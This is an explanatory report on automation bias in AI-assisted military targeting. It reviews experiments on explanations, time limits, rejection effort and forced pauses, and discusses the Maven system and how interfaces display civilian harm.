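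Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Explanations made no significant difference to either figure, but the two groups that received them opened all the evidence only 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 83% for the group that didn't. An explanation may therefore discourage people from looking at the evidence it summarises, which would be dangerous if the summary left out important evidence.

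These participants were much better at rejecting wrong advice than the people judging cars, and the documents are a plausible reason. But everyone had the documents, so we can't tell from this experiment how much they helped. The tasks also differed, and these participants could easily express doubt by choosing to do more research. Placing the documents on the screen probably encouraged people to read them. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people opened links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time.

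In the experiment, the researchers balanced high and low certainty across right and wrong verdicts, so a high confidence figure did not indicate that the AI was right. Participants were still more likely to use verdicts with high certainty (63%) than those with low certainty (47%).

Other experiments suggest that explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after they read explanations, but they were no more accurate than with the AI's prediction alone. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and others with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. In a tutoring task in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), highlighting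 the relevant text had no notable effect on how often wrong suggestions misled people.

As an exception, *AI, Take the Wheel* cites Vasconcelos and others (2023), who found that explanations improved reliance when they showed where and why an AI might fail. For Christo, such an explanation might be a note that nobody has checked the translation, rather than another reason to believe the score.

### Does explainability protect civilians?

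In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, argues that commanders need explanations to meet their legal duties. He writes that it is hard to verify a target without knowing what information led the system to recommend it and how the system weighed that information. A commander who relies on a system's proportionality assessment also needs to know how it balanced civilian harm against military advantage. Sullivan thinks recent policy has neglected the issue, and notes that a 2023 US-led declaration on military AI doesn't mention explainability.

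In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair a system, while the people using it need to know when it will work and when it will fail. He compares sophisticated AI to animals in combat roles, whose handlers can work with them safely without fully understanding why they behave as they do. He also worries that explainability could become a "check box" that makes users less alert to mistakes.

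Wood's argument works better for autonomous weapons, his main subject, than for target nominations. A dog's handler may need only to predict what the dog will do, but an operator has to decide whether this man is a fighter, and knowing that the system is usually right isn't enough to decide that. So Sullivan is right that the operator needs the information behind the recommendation. The experiments give less support to his claim that the operator also needs to know how the system weighed that information, since people who saw more of an AI's reasoning did not become clearly better at rejecting its mistakes.

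Suppose operators reviewed the earlier list of 90 fighters and 10 civilians, and accepted right and wrong advice as often as participants did in these experiments.

| Task and display | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Civilians as a share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, overall verdict only | 61 | 5.6 | 8.4% |
| Cars, separate verdicts and explanations | 70 | 6.5 | 8.5% |
| Vehicles, simpler display | 77 | 2.8 | 3.5% |
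| Vehicles, fuller display | 82 | 2.7 | 3.2% |

These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, because the people studied were car buyers and students, not targeting staff. With the fullest car display, operators would approve strikes on more fighters and more civilians, in almost the same proportions as before. The fuller vehicle display does better, because operators would approve strikes on more fighters but no more civilians. It would still prevent very few strikes on civilians mistaken for fighters, and the extra strikes on fighters could kill people nearby.

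Persuasive explanations might do more good on warnings than on nominations. For instance, a vivid account of why the software suspects that a child is in the truck's cab could make the operator more likely to stop. *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press article from iStart, describes an experiment in which people screening new ideas were especially likely to follow an AI's advice to reject an idea when the advice came with an explanation. This was harmful there because some of the rejected ideas were good, but the same effect may make operators quicker to heed a warning about civilians. Nobody seems to have tested this.

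## Time limits, the effort of disagreeing and forced pauses

The interface determines how much work it takes for an operator to reject a nomination they doubt. If rejecting it means filling in a form before time runs out, the operator may approve a strike they would have refused had rejecting been easier. Designers can also deliberately add work to approvals by making the operator stop and think first.

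### The same decision on two screens

Suppose two operators receive Christo's nomination. They have the same evidence, the same doubts and three minutes to decide.

On the first screen, the "approve" button is already selected, so the operator can accept by pressing one key. To reject, the operator has to click "reject", choose a reason from a list, type an explanation and send the case to a supervisor. Rejecting takes about 40 seconds.

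On the second screen, neither button is preselected. Both choices open the same box, where the operator names the deciding piece of evidence. Approving and rejecting each take about ten seconds.

It is understandable to require analysts to give written reasons for rejections but not for approvals. A commander may well want to know why an analyst dismissed a threat, and the reasons help engineers find the software's mistakes. Approvals may seem to need no explanation because the software has already supplied one.

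Still, the first screen favours approval. The selected button is the default, the outcome if the operator does as little as possible, and it may look like the choice the army expects. The form makes rejection more tiring, especially late in a shift. The countdown makes the form a bigger obstacle, because an operator with 30 seconds left has time to approve but not to finish a rejection. If the system also treats a lack of response as approval, an operator who is still filling in the form when time runs out will have approved the strike.

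Some arithmetic shows what the extra effort does. Let *p* be the chance, in the operator's view, that the nomination is wrong. Approving has an expected cost of *pW*, where *W* is the cost of a wrong approval. Rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*M* + *e*, where *M* is the cost of rejecting a real fighter and *e* is the extra effort of rejecting. The operator does better to reject when:

*p* > (*M* + *e*) ÷ (*W* + *M*)

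If each mistake counts as a loss of 10 and rejecting takes no extra effort, the operator should reject whenever *p* is above 50%. If the form adds an effort of 4, the threshold rises to 70%. An operator who thinks Christo is 60% likely to be a civilian would therefore approve him on the first screen and reject him on the second.

The form's effect depends on how bad each mistake seems to the operator. For someone who considers killing a civilian ten times worse than missing a fighter, the form raises the threshold only from 9% to 13%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people rely on AI, similarly reports that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth much more to them. The form is probably most harmful when the operator has stopped picturing the person who could be killed.

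With the form, the operator must be surer before rejecting a recommendation but is no better able to tell fighters from civilians. The form should therefore lead to more wrong approvals and fewer wrong rejections.

### When correcting the software takes extra work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how people decide when agreeing and disagreeing with an AI take unequal effort. Its 2,784 participants, all in the United States, each saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to judge whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and made some of them wrong.

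All participants could accept a figure with a click. Some could also reject one with a click, while the others had to type the correct value. The researchers used the first three tables for a separate test and measured performance on the other seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Participants who had to type a value made significantly fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, as expected from the arithmetic above. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for age, attitudes and other characteristics.

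With four wrong figures and three right ones, accuracy could rise only if the rate of wrong rejections fell by more than four percentage points for every three that the rate of wrong acceptances rose. Beck and colleagues describe the effect as a "weak tendency" to avoid work. In their abstract, they mention only the reduced engagement and the wrong acceptances, which makes the extra step sound more damaging than it was.

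In a targeting cell, the same shift could raise an operator's accuracy while the operator approved strikes on more civilians, as happened with operator C.

Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers, about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. Equal buttons wouldn't help much with errors of that last kind. An operator might notice that a name on the screen doesn't match the phone's registration, but not that a common greeting in Christo's dialect sounds like a threat in translation.

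A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't improve performance. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, whereas many of the Australian cadets said they had stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures.

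Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether each figure is correct and another supply the corrections. A targeting cell could divide the work in a similar way by letting the operator reject a nomination with one click and asking someone else to write up the reasons later. The army would still have a record of the reasons, and rejecting a nomination wouldn't take the operator extra time.

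A suggestion can also reduce effort before the operator chooses a button. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), domain experts doing a labelling task took a median of 3 seconds to find a label when software offered suggestions and 6 seconds when it didn't. The suggestions also significantly affected how often the experts searched for labels themselves. On a targeting screen, the equivalent might be searching for a second source.

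### A wrong assistant and a 30-second clock

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), from the University of Pennsylvania, reports the best-known recent figures on people following a wrong AI. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants answered seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

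Most participants could consult a chatbot beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They chose to consult it about half the time, and when they did, they followed 79.8% of its wrong answers. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half its answers were wrong.

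In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had no time limit. If time ran out, the researchers counted the answer as wrong. "Regular users" in the table are people who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Right advice followed, when consulted | 80.3% | 67.4% |
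| Wrong advice followed, when consulted | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Puzzles solved by regular users when the chatbot was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Puzzles solved by regular users when the chatbot was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

The time limit made people worse at solving puzzles but no more likely to follow wrong advice. This is hard to reconcile with how Gupta (2026) describes the study in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, a *Stanford Daily* opinion article about military AI. Gupta writes that the time limit roughly tripled the odds that people would surrender to a faulty AI instead of overriding it.

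In Shaw and Nave's paper, a time limit tripled the odds of following wrong advice, but only relative to rejecting it and then solving the puzzle. In their pooled data, the limit cut the share of these successful rejections by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%. The share of people who rejected the advice but still gave a wrong answer rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. About 80% followed the wrong advice with the limit, compared with 76% without it. The odds tripled mainly because successful rejections became rare. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a margin of error from almost no increase to nearly ten times the odds.

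The difference matters because a targeting operator only has to approve or reject a nomination, not solve a puzzle. If Christo is a baker, rejecting the nomination spares him even if the operator hasn't worked out who he is. The experiment provides little evidence that a short limit leads to more wrong approvals. It does show that people reason less well under pressure, and an operator who can't work out what is wrong with a nomination may find it hard to justify rejecting it, particularly on the first of the two screens.

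Beck and colleagues, however, cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and others in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time. In Beck and colleagues' own experiment, participants who spent longer on the task accepted fewer wrong figures but also rejected more right ones. Participants chose their own pace, so the extra time may not have caused the difference.

A time limit can also be too short for anyone to check the advice. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors made under such conditions aren't automation bias. They discuss reports that Israeli analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on targets nominated by Lavender. They argue that if the analysts had no time to verify a target, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system, so responsibility would lie largely with the people who set the pace.

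In the third Pennsylvania experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, against 20.0% in the comparison group, and followed slightly more of the right advice. Because they received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects. Feedback seems more likely to have caused the improvement, since the bonus in the emissions task had no effect, but operators approving real strikes can rarely get feedback in time.

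### Steps that interrupt approval

Forced pauses, which researchers usually call *cognitive forcing functions*, are meant to encourage some of the same care without feedback. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor might have to name an alternative illness before accepting a diagnosis, or take a "diagnostic time-out".

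A designer could hide Christo's score at first. In one version, the operator reads the evidence, records a judgement and only then sees the score of seven. This should stop the score from influencing how the operator first interprets Christo's phone calls, and it makes any disagreement with the software clear. In another, the evidence appears immediately and the score appears 30 seconds later, in the hope that the operator will form a view in the meantime. The score could also stay hidden until the operator asks for it, though some operators would never ask and others would probably ask every time.

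Alternatively, the screen could show the score from the start but require another step before the operator can approve. That step might be a question, such as "What would you expect to see if this man were a civilian?" An operator who takes the question seriously might think of a regular workplace and check where the three camera sightings occurred. Or the software could search for evidence against its own recommendation and display that first.

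Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools of this kind, which they call sources of "epistemic friction". A *reflection machine* prompts people to examine their reasons for a decision, for example by asking questions. A *defeater*, in philosophy, is a reason to give up a belief or hold it less firmly. Some defeaters suggest that the belief is false, such as a record showing that Christo works at a bakery. Others weaken the grounds for the belief without suggesting that it is false, such as a note that no translator has checked his message.

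The second kind may be more useful in targeting, because software can often detect that a check is missing even when it has no evidence that a man is a civilian. Jovchevski and colleagues expect, on philosophical grounds, that both tools will reduce weak and strong automation bias. Strong bias looks harder to reduce, because the operator can read a defeater and follow the advice anyway.

### What the tests of forced pauses found

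*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), an early test, analysed the answers of 199 online participants who looked at pictures of meals. Their task was to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and correctly identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates 75% of the time. In the other cases, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested removing one that contained few carbohydrates.

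Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others had to click a button to see them, make their own choice first or wait 30 seconds. The three pauses did not differ significantly from one another, so the researchers combined them. These are the results for the choice of which ingredient to remove:

| | Wrong suggestion followed | Right choice when the AI was wrong | Right choice overall |
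|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Does not apply | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forced pause | 48% | 27% | 57% |

With the pauses, people followed fewer wrong suggestions and made the right choice more than three times as often when the AI was wrong. But they still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI, so the pauses removed only part of the harm from the wrong suggestions.

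Participants did no better overall with a pause, which suggests that they made less use of the AI when it was right. The AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, and the averages imply that participants chose correctly on about 67% of those meals with a pause and 72% without one. On the list of 90 fighters and 10 civilians, operators with the same rates would approve about 60 fighters and 5 civilians with a pause, and 65 fighters and 6 civilians without one. They would be slightly better at telling fighters from civilians with a pause, and somewhat more reluctant to approve anyone.

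Participants rated the system as more complex with a pause (2.95 out of 5) than without one (2.64). When suggestions were wrong, they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An army that chose its interface based on operators' preferences could easily pick the one that lets the most errors through.

The benefit was also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues grouped participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys mental effort. Among high scorers, pauses reduced the share of wrong suggestions followed from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, the share fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance. Targeting staff would presumably include both kinds of people.

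*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a more selective pause. Whenever participants rated their trust in the AI above 8 out of 10, they had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before they could answer. This reduced over-reliance and made their final decisions more accurate. A message that the AI was thinking, meant for times when trust was low, had little effect. Showing arguments against the recommendation when trust was high and arguments for it when trust was low improved both reliance and accuracy.

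A selective pause takes less time overall than one that appears in every case. If an operator has three minutes, a 30-second wait takes a sixth of them, though the time isn't wasted if the operator spends it reading the evidence. But the system has to detect when the operator trusts it too much. Staff in a targeting cell might get tired of rating their trust, or learn that a lower rating removes the wait.

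Cognitive forcing was less effective in a task that has more in common with targeting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three different forcing steps failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects, which is accurate for the experiments on meals and on trust but too simple as a general conclusion.

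The effort needed to check the advice may explain some of the difference. *AI Watchdog* also describes five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Forced pauses may have a similar limit. Someone judging a picture of a meal can use the pause to look for the bread again, but someone judging a prediction of violence or a message in an unfamiliar dialect may have nothing to look at that would settle the question.

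### How much applies to targeting

None of these experiments used a targeting task or involved any risk to civilians, even a simulated one. Beck and colleagues, Shaw and Nave, and Buçinca and colleagues all varied the interface or the time limit and included wrong advice, but their participants were checking emissions, solving puzzles and choosing food, respectively.

In the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, participants committed to an answer before the robot gave its advice, yet they reversed most of their identifications when it disagreed. Neither these experiments nor the aircraft studies included a group that saw the advice first, so reversals might have been even more common without the early commitment. But committing first clearly wasn't enough to protect people who had only a faint memory to set against a confident adviser.

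Making a judgement before seeing the software's advice would probably help an operator more when they have real evidence and enough time to examine it. But an operator who has already recorded "fighter" may be reluctant to change that judgement when the software warns that the man is a civilian. A designer could avoid this by asking the operator to judge nominated targets first but showing warnings about civilians immediately.

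### When a pause becomes another click

People tend to respond less to something they encounter repeatedly, which psychologists call *habituation*. Suppose an operator reviews 100 nominations a day, 95 of them correct, and before each approval the screen asks what would show that the target is a civilian. On the first day the operator thinks about the question. Even if the answers expose all five errors, they don't change the decision on the other 95 nominations. After a few weeks the operator may be pasting in "no civilian indicators observed" without looking. Every target would then appear in the record as carefully checked, which could mislead a commander or an investigator more than having no record.

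The experiments were too short to show how quickly this happens. Buçinca's participants answered 26 questions in about 15 minutes, Beck's checked ten tables, and Shaw and Nave's worked on seven puzzles. Beck and colleagues warn that typing corrections might feel more burdensome in a longer task and lead people to accept more errors. A pause may therefore help less over a month of night shifts than it did in a 15-minute experiment.

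Pauses differ in how easily an operator can turn them into a routine. A confirmation box with one button needs no thought even the first time. A fixed wait gives the operator time to read, but the operator can spend it looking at another screen. A pause that requires the operator to name the decisive piece of evidence is harder to complete automatically, because the answer should change from case to case. A supervisor can also spot an operator who keeps giving the same answer. Reserving the pause for cases with a specific weakness, such as an old record or an unchecked translation, would make it rarer and give the operator something definite to look for. But operators might then relax when no pause appears, even if the software has missed a weakness.

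An army could also test whether its operators are still checking the system's advice. Beck and colleagues suggest that future experiments place deliberate errors throughout a task and adapt the task according to whether people notice them. In a targeting cell, the errors would be false nominations of people or buildings known to be civilian. An operator who approved one would be told within seconds, which would provide some of the feedback that real strikes don't. The software would have to remove every false nomination from the list, whatever the operator had decided, because a single one left in could lead to a real strike on one of those people or buildings.

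## Why an interface built for speed can raise civilian harm

Forced pauses and planted errors slow operators down, so an army that wants faster decisions has a reason to leave both out of the interface. The resulting harm to civilians depends partly on how much evidence operators want before they approve a strike and on how many nominations they review.

### How much evidence is enough

*Signal detection theory* describes how a person or machine should decide whether something, in this case a valid target, is present when the evidence is ambiguous. Fighters visit their army's bases more often than bakers do, but some bakers deliver bread there, so the three camera sightings of Christo could fit either. The *evidence ratio* is how likely the sightings would be if he were a fighter, divided by how likely they would be if he were a civilian. A ratio of 1 means the sightings favour neither answer.

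Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, set out the rule that an ideal decision-maker would follow. Applied to targeting, it means the operator should approve when:

evidence ratio > odds of a non-target × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a wrong approval) ÷ (value of a correct approval + cost of a miss)

The odds of a non-target are the chance that the person is a civilian divided by the chance that he is a fighter, before the operator looks at the evidence. Everything to the right of the ">" sign is the threshold. It rises if civilians are more common or killing one counts for more, and falls if missing a fighter counts for more.

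Advice changes the odds. Suppose 1,000 men live in a district and 200 of them are fighters. For any one of these men, the odds of a non-target are 800 to 200, or 4. The software then nominates 160 men, 152 of them fighters and 8 of them civilians, so 5% of its nominations are wrong. For a nominated man, the odds are 8 to 152, or about 0.05. If only mistakes count and correct decisions have no value of their own, the thresholds are:

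| Cost of a wrong approval compared with a miss | Evidence ratio needed without the software | Evidence ratio needed after a nomination |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4 | 0.05 |
| 10 times as high | 40 | 0.5 |
| 100 times as high | 400 | 5.3 |

If approving a civilian and rejecting a fighter are equally bad mistakes, the operator should approve a nominated man unless the evidence favours his being a civilian by more than 19 to 1. If approving a civilian is 100 times as bad, the operator should approve only if the evidence favours his being a fighter by more than 5 to 1.

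An interface can lower the threshold by hiding harm to civilians. Suppose the screen shows every fighter who got away but no civilian who died. An operator who at first treats a wrong approval as 100 times worse than a miss may come to see it as little more than a wasted missile. The threshold then falls from 5.3 to 0.05, although the software and the evidence have not changed.

An operator who has no time to look at the evidence can't tell correct nominations from wrong ones. If 5% of nominations are wrong, that operator should approve all of them if a wrong approval is less than 19 times as bad as rejecting a correct nomination, and none if it is more than 19 times as bad. Time pressure therefore doesn't have to produce wrong approvals, but it does when the operator, or whoever set the pace, gives civilian deaths too little weight. More accurate software makes this easier to do, because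 the break-even point rises from 19 to 99 if only 1% of nominations are wrong.

Douer and Meyer's rule assumes that the operator knows how accurate the software is and has some evidence of their own. If the software in the example nominated 80 civilians instead of 8, an operator who still believed the error rate was 5% would use a threshold ten times too low. The analyst in Christo's case doesn't know the error rate, and nearly all the evidence on the screen came through the same software.

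### Six nominations an hour or fifty

The threshold applies to one decision, but an operator makes many in a shift. Suppose again that 5% of nominations are wrong. With a slow screen, an operator handles 6 nominations an hour and passes 30% of the errors. With a fast one, the operator handles 50 and passes 60%. These rates are invented. The number of wrong approvals is:

slow screen: 6 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.09 an hour

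fast screen: 50 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 1.5 an hour

The operator makes a wrong approval about every 11 hours on the slow screen and three every two hours on the fast one, nearly 17 times as many. If the operator approves all the valid nominations on both screens, the share of approvals that are wrong roughly doubles, from 1.6% to 3.1%. The rest of the increase comes from the operator approving more than eight times as many nominations.

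The experiments on time limits give little reason to assume that haste doubles the share of errors people accept, but most of the increase doesn't depend on that assumption. If the operator with the fast screen accepted only 30% of the errors, they would still make 0.75 wrong approvals an hour. To hold that rate to 0.09, the operator would have to catch more than 96% of the errors while working eight times as fast.

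The increase is much smaller if the number of nominations is fixed. With 60 nominations in total, the slow screen takes ten hours and produces 0.9 wrong approvals, while the fast one takes 72 minutes and produces 1.8, twice as many. Wrong approvals rise seventeenfold only if the army uses the time it saves to process more nominations.

### What is known about Maven

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented example of a targeting interface whose users have set speed goals. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over.

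*Kill Chain*, a 2026 essay critical of the system, reconstructs its interface from Palantir's demonstrations, conference talks and instructional material for military users. Operators see either a map with layers of data or a board with a column for each stage of targeting. Targets move across the board from left to right, like tasks in project-management software. Three clicks turn a point on the map into a formal detection and send it into this process. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* reports that a Pentagon official demonstrating the step described it as "left click, right click, left click".

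The system then ranks the available pairings of weapons with aircraft or other platforms, and an officer chooses one. Depending on the user, the package goes to another officer for approval or moves on to execution. The ranking resembles the lists in Rovira's simulation, where accuracy fell sharply when the top entry was wrong. But the three clicks only start the process, and public accounts don't establish how much checking happens between the last click and the strike.

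heise online's *Palantir defends its role in the kill chain* reports that analysts used to move information by hand between eight or nine systems, which Maven replaced with one interface. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that Palantir can also automate parts of its platform so that a person approves a target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet.

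The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven with technology companies in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* presents as a success story. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a team of 20 used Maven to do work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. By 2024, according to *Kill Chain*, the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Divided among 20 people, that is 50 an hour each, or one every 72 seconds, the same rate as the fast screen in the example.

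The pace in actual use seems to have been much lower, at least in the war in Ukraine. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, reports that the 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 possible targets to Ukrainian forces on its busiest day, an average of 11 an hour for the whole unit. The comparison is rough because a "decision" may be much smaller than nominating a target, such as confirming one label. More recent operations have been larger. Officials told Breaking Defense that Maven helped plan and coordinate 13,000 airstrikes on Iran (*'Insatiable appetite' for AI*).

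Kraus also quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer may have stopped checking, but frequent agreement alone doesn't show this, and none of these accounts of Maven's speed includes the number of wrong detections operators accepted.

### Speed and errors caught

Evaluations of interfaces often report speed, which may be partly because speed is easier to measure than the number of errors operators catch. The software can time every click, but someone must establish which nominations were wrong before the caught errors can be counted.

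*Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) proposes several measures for software that helps people detect and identify drones. These include the time an operator takes to acknowledge an alert, to point a camera at the object and to decide whether it is a threat. They also include the false alarm rate, as a sign of whether the interface prevents overload, and the number of objects the interface can track before it slows down. Decision time does not measure accuracy, so an operator who quickly mistook a bird for a hostile drone would score well on it.

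These measures make more sense for counter-drone work than for planned strikes, because a drone carrying explosives may leave operators only a few tens of seconds to respond. Doroftei and colleagues also recommend features that should make errors easier to notice, such as showing how old the data is and putting the latest camera image beside the object's track. They recommend reducing clicks as well, which would make checking easier if it applied to opening the camera view, but would make the check easier to skip if it applied to approving a strike.

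Different measures make the two invented screens look very different:

| Measure | Slow screen | Fast screen |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations handled an hour | 6 | 50 |
| Time for each nomination | 10 minutes | 72 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| Errors caught | 70% | 40% |
| Wrong approvals an hour | 0.09 | 1.5 |

An evaluator who reported only the first three measures would describe the screen as eight times as fast and almost as accurate. As with operator C, overall accuracy does not show the extra wrong approvals.

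Another possible measure is how much the operator contributes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a score from 0 to 1 based on how well the software's output predicts the operator's choices. An operator who always follows the software scores 0, and one whose choices have no connection with its output scores 1. The paper's analysis of autonomous weapons finds that the score is often low even when the person has major functions. In Douer and Meyer's later laboratory experiments, the model's predictions correlated strongly with people's behavior.

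A low score would show that an approval step has little effect, but a high score wouldn't show that the step protects anyone. An operator who rejected nominations at random would score above zero without being any better at telling civilians from fighters.

An army can also mislead itself by counting what its system produces. *Kill Chain* describes Operation Igloo White, in which the United States scattered about 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail during the Vietnam War. Computers used the signals to predict where supply convoys would be, and aircraft attacked those places. The sensors detected vibrations but couldn't distinguish a truck from an ox cart. The US Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks over the campaign. The CIA reported that the trucks claimed for a single year outnumbered those believed to exist in all of North Vietnam.

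The essay offers the 2003 invasion of Iraq as evidence that slower decisions can be better. It cites a study by US lieutenant colonel John Fyfe of the centre that directed the air war, where British and American officers led different shifts. The British officers reconsidered risks more methodically before approving an attack, and their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. This suggests that methodical review can help, but the British also worked under stricter rules of engagement. A shift that approves fewer attacks has fewer chances to make a mistake, so a fair comparison would need the number of harmful errors per attack.

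### How civilians appear on the screen

An operator can weigh the danger to civilians only if the interface shows that civilians may be present. It can show this with a list of protected places, an estimate of casualties or labels on individual people.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir's Collateral Concern Check Framework, a tool that requires operators to search the area around a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and housing. The search always includes the global No Strike List. The customer chooses the other data, the search radius and how many times to run the search during the targeting process.

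The required search is a useful safeguard, but its settings and data largely determine what it finds. Suppose an army sets the radius at 200 metres and there is a clinic 230 metres away. The search will miss the clinic, even if the weapon could damage it. It will also miss a school that has opened next to the target if nobody has added it to the data, a danger the strike in Minab made clear. If the screen then reads "no concerns found", the operator may conclude that no civilians are nearby. "No matches within 200 metres, records last updated in 2019" would be harder to misread.

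Palantir acknowledges that the No Strike List can be out of date. Its engineers propose adding phone-location data, recent photographs, social media posts and reports from aid organisations. Staff rarely have time to search these sources by hand. A related application, Target Workbench, can use AI to detect civilians in them, and the operator confirms or rejects each detection. This use of speed is promising, but the company described it at a trade event and the magazine reports no test results, so it is unclear how many civilians the software misses or how many correct detections operators reject.

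Staff also estimate how many civilians a strike might kill. In the decision rule, expected deaths near a genuine target reduce the value of a correct approval, which raises the threshold. For example, if the value of hitting a fighter plus the loss from missing him is 10, and the expected harm to his neighbours subtracts 5, the operator needs an evidence ratio twice as high. The legal test of proportionality isn't a calculation of this kind.

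A cut-off can hide how many civilians a strike is expected to kill. US forces have at times required a more senior officer to approve strikes expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Israel's military reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for each high-level Hamas operative from one to 15. Israel says that human analysts make the final decisions and that those decisions comply with the law. If a screen showed only "within limit", a strike with one expected civilian death and a strike with 14 would look the same.

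An interface that counts only confirmed civilians can leave unidentified people out of its estimate of civilian harm. Suppose a camera shows four people entering a fighter's house, but nobody can tell who they are. The screen can accurately show "confirmed civilians: 0", but if each person has an even chance of being a civilian, a strike that kills all four would kill two civilians on average.

### An unidentified person in a farmhouse

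In *What I don’t know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch tested how people judge a strike when they know nothing about a bystander. Their first experiment, in 2016, had 464 Americans read about a US pilot deciding whether to bomb a farmhouse in Iraq. A member of Islamic State (ISIS) who made chemical weapons was inside with a second person, whose description varied.

The share of participants who said the pilot should fire was 24.2% when the second person was an innocent civilian, 77.9% when he was another ISIS soldier, and 58.5% when nothing was known about him. The result for the unknown person was closer to the result for the soldier than to the result for the civilian. When the experiment was repeated in 2020, 18 of the 37 people who read about the unidentified bystander supported the strike.

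People seem to have acted on a guess that the unidentified bystander was slightly more likely than not to belong to ISIS, so Danielson and colleagues' conclusion that people tend to treat such bystanders as guilty until proven innocent is somewhat too strong. When they asked another 93 Americans about the man, 61% thought he belonged to ISIS, and the average estimate of the chance was 58%. If participants had supported the strike at the rate for a soldier with 58% probability and at the rate for a civilian otherwise, about 55% would have supported it, which is only slightly below the actual figure.

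If participants had presumed civilian status in cases of doubt, as the law requires, support should have been near 24%. But supporting the strike doesn't necessarily mean supporting a crime, since killing one civilian to stop a maker of chemical weapons could be proportionate.

The effect also varied between countries. In a sample of 297 people in the United Kingdom, 32.5% supported bombing the unidentified person, which wasn't significantly more than for any other bystander. British participants were less inclined to believe in "total war", the view that civilians and soldiers are equally legitimate targets. Danielson and colleagues suggest this explains the difference.

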